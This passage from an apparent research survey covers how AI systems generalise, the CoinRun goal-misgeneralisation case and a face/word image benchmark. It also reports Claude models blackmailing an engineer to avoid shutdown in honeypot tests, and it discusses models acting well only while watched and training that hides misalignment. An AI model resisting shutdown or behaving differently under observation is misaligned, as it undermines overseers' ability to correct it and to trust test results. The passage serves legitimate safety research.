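| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

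The average score with the basic prompt was 0.30. All nine models scored below chance because the two cues always point to different answers in the test, and the models followed the surface feature about 70% of the time. Extra examples made no difference because each example fits both explanations equally well.

Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open why the models prefer the surface feature. The models could match options to values accurately when the researchers named the values, so the hard part seems to be working out from the examples which value is at stake, whereas formal language is easy to spot. Step-by-step reasoning may have lowered scores because the models' explanations often mentioned surface features.

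The examples never show which cue matters, so a score of 0.30 doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to understand values. Someone who has picked the formal assistant 40 times may simply like formality. As in Abbe and colleagues' experiments with unseen inputs, the test shows which explanation a model defaults to. The last column is more worrying, because the models still scored 0.33 on average after the researchers had told them what to look for.

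A human baseline would help. In one check, people predicted the value-based choice in 91% of 200 trials, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. People who had to infer it from the examples might also score below 0.50. Researchers could also include a few examples that separate the value from the feature and measure how many a model needs, as in the dose–response tests of rare regions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

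### Noticing that two goals fit

A system could also notice the ambiguity and ask. Plaut argues for this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* because no training set can cover every situation. His example is CoinRun, a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

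Plaut and his collaborators let the agent hand control to a mentor when it was unsure. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because moving a small coin is a subtle change.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes an image benchmark that the company Aligned AI built for a simpler version of the problem. In its labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read either the face or the word. The algorithm also receives unlabelled images, some of which pair a smile with "SAD" or another expression with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, so that a person can choose the intended one.

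The fewer conflicting images an algorithm needs, the better. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicting. The baseline is about 75%, not 50%, because if both classifiers use the word, for example, one is always right and the other is right half the time.

A commenter on the post objected that this tests clustering more than distribution shift. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, find the two that match the labelled images, and build both classifiers from there. Aligned AI replied that it intended the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring after deployment, when a system receives unlabelled examples of new situations. Both points seem right. The benchmark is a useful test of whether a system can separate two ideas after seeing examples where they conflict, but it doesn't test what the system does the first time they conflict.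 It is also a weak test of generalisation to harder cases, since a smile paired with the wrong word is no harder to recognise.

### Training Claude on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a deployed model. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in honeypots, which are fictional tests that tempt a model to pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots.

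| Extra training | Text used (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with the model declining | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar honeypots lowered the score on this test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on conversations where a user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice did as well on the honeypots with 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall result on an audit. These conversations were much further from the test, in which Claude itself has the dilemma and can act.

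The distance probably explains only part of the result. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the responses therefore mattered a great deal, and the advice data differs from the honeypot data in both its situations and how its responses were written. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same honeypots, which can overfit the test even when no training example resembles it, so the separate audit is better evidence.

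Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on synthetic honeypots, shows the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

### Withholding safety scenarios or training on them

These results support withholding honeypots from training. If developers train on honeypots, they can no longer infer much from a good honeypot score about how the model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They make an exception for narrow faults, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards, where the only aim is to fix that specific behaviour.

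*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues instead that developers should train on the decisions that worry people most, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, or whether to take charge of events for humanity's benefit. On this view, it seems reckless to hope that good behaviour on small tasks will extend to these decisions when developers could train on them directly. Including a small share of such examples, in widely varied settings, might also have little downside.

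There is some evidence that varied training helps. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused software tools and more complex instructions to ordinary safety training, honeypot scores improved faster. But the post warns that broad training could give false confidence. If a system's other training rewards seeking power, the system may abandon a final lesson that it is a harmless assistant once it reasons carefully about its goals.

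Developers can train on some scenarios and test on others by dividing them by type. Suppose they have 20 types, including blackmail, sabotage and escaping control. They could train on 16 and reserve four for the final test. Splitting individual scenarios at random would make the test much weaker, because a model tested on one blackmail story would have trained on others. If a reserved type reveals a failure and developers add it to training, they need a new type to replace it in the test.

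This still leaves the released model untrained on the reserved types, which may be the most dangerous. Developers could train trial copies, leaving a different group of types out of each copy's training, and then test each copy on the group it wasn't trained on. If the copies behave well, the training method seems to generalise, and developers can train the final model on nearly everything. They should still keep a small reserve for testing, since the final model will differ from all the copies. For a large model, repeating only the last stage of training would reduce the cost.

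### Hard cases that nobody can check

All this evidence assumes that hard cases with known answers resemble cases that no one can check. The resemblance is weakest where human experts supplied the answers. On those questions, "true" and "what experts would conclude" give the same label, just as truth and the expected answer were the same for Jayabahu's allies. A model that learned to predict experts would pass at every level of difficulty and be wrong only where experts are. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that models could succeed on all their tasks by imitating human judgement.

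A better test would use answers that don't depend on anyone's judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test where a model reads two blog posts and predicts which one a man wrote. Models are far better at this than people, but the dataset records the correct answer. Prompting a model with people's unreliable labels failed to bring out its full ability. Computer-checked proofs could provide similarly independent answers in mathematics. Nothing comparable can confirm that an AI made the right ethical decision in a situation too complicated for people to follow.

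Real cases may also be messier than test questions, and some have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues found that their methods produced about the same confidence for political opinions as for mathematics. They warn that without correct answers to compare with, a method's failures can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

Supervision is another difference. Plaut points out that a model might behave well only while people are watching. Researchers can make a test look unsupervised, but they always read the results, and a capable model may realise this.
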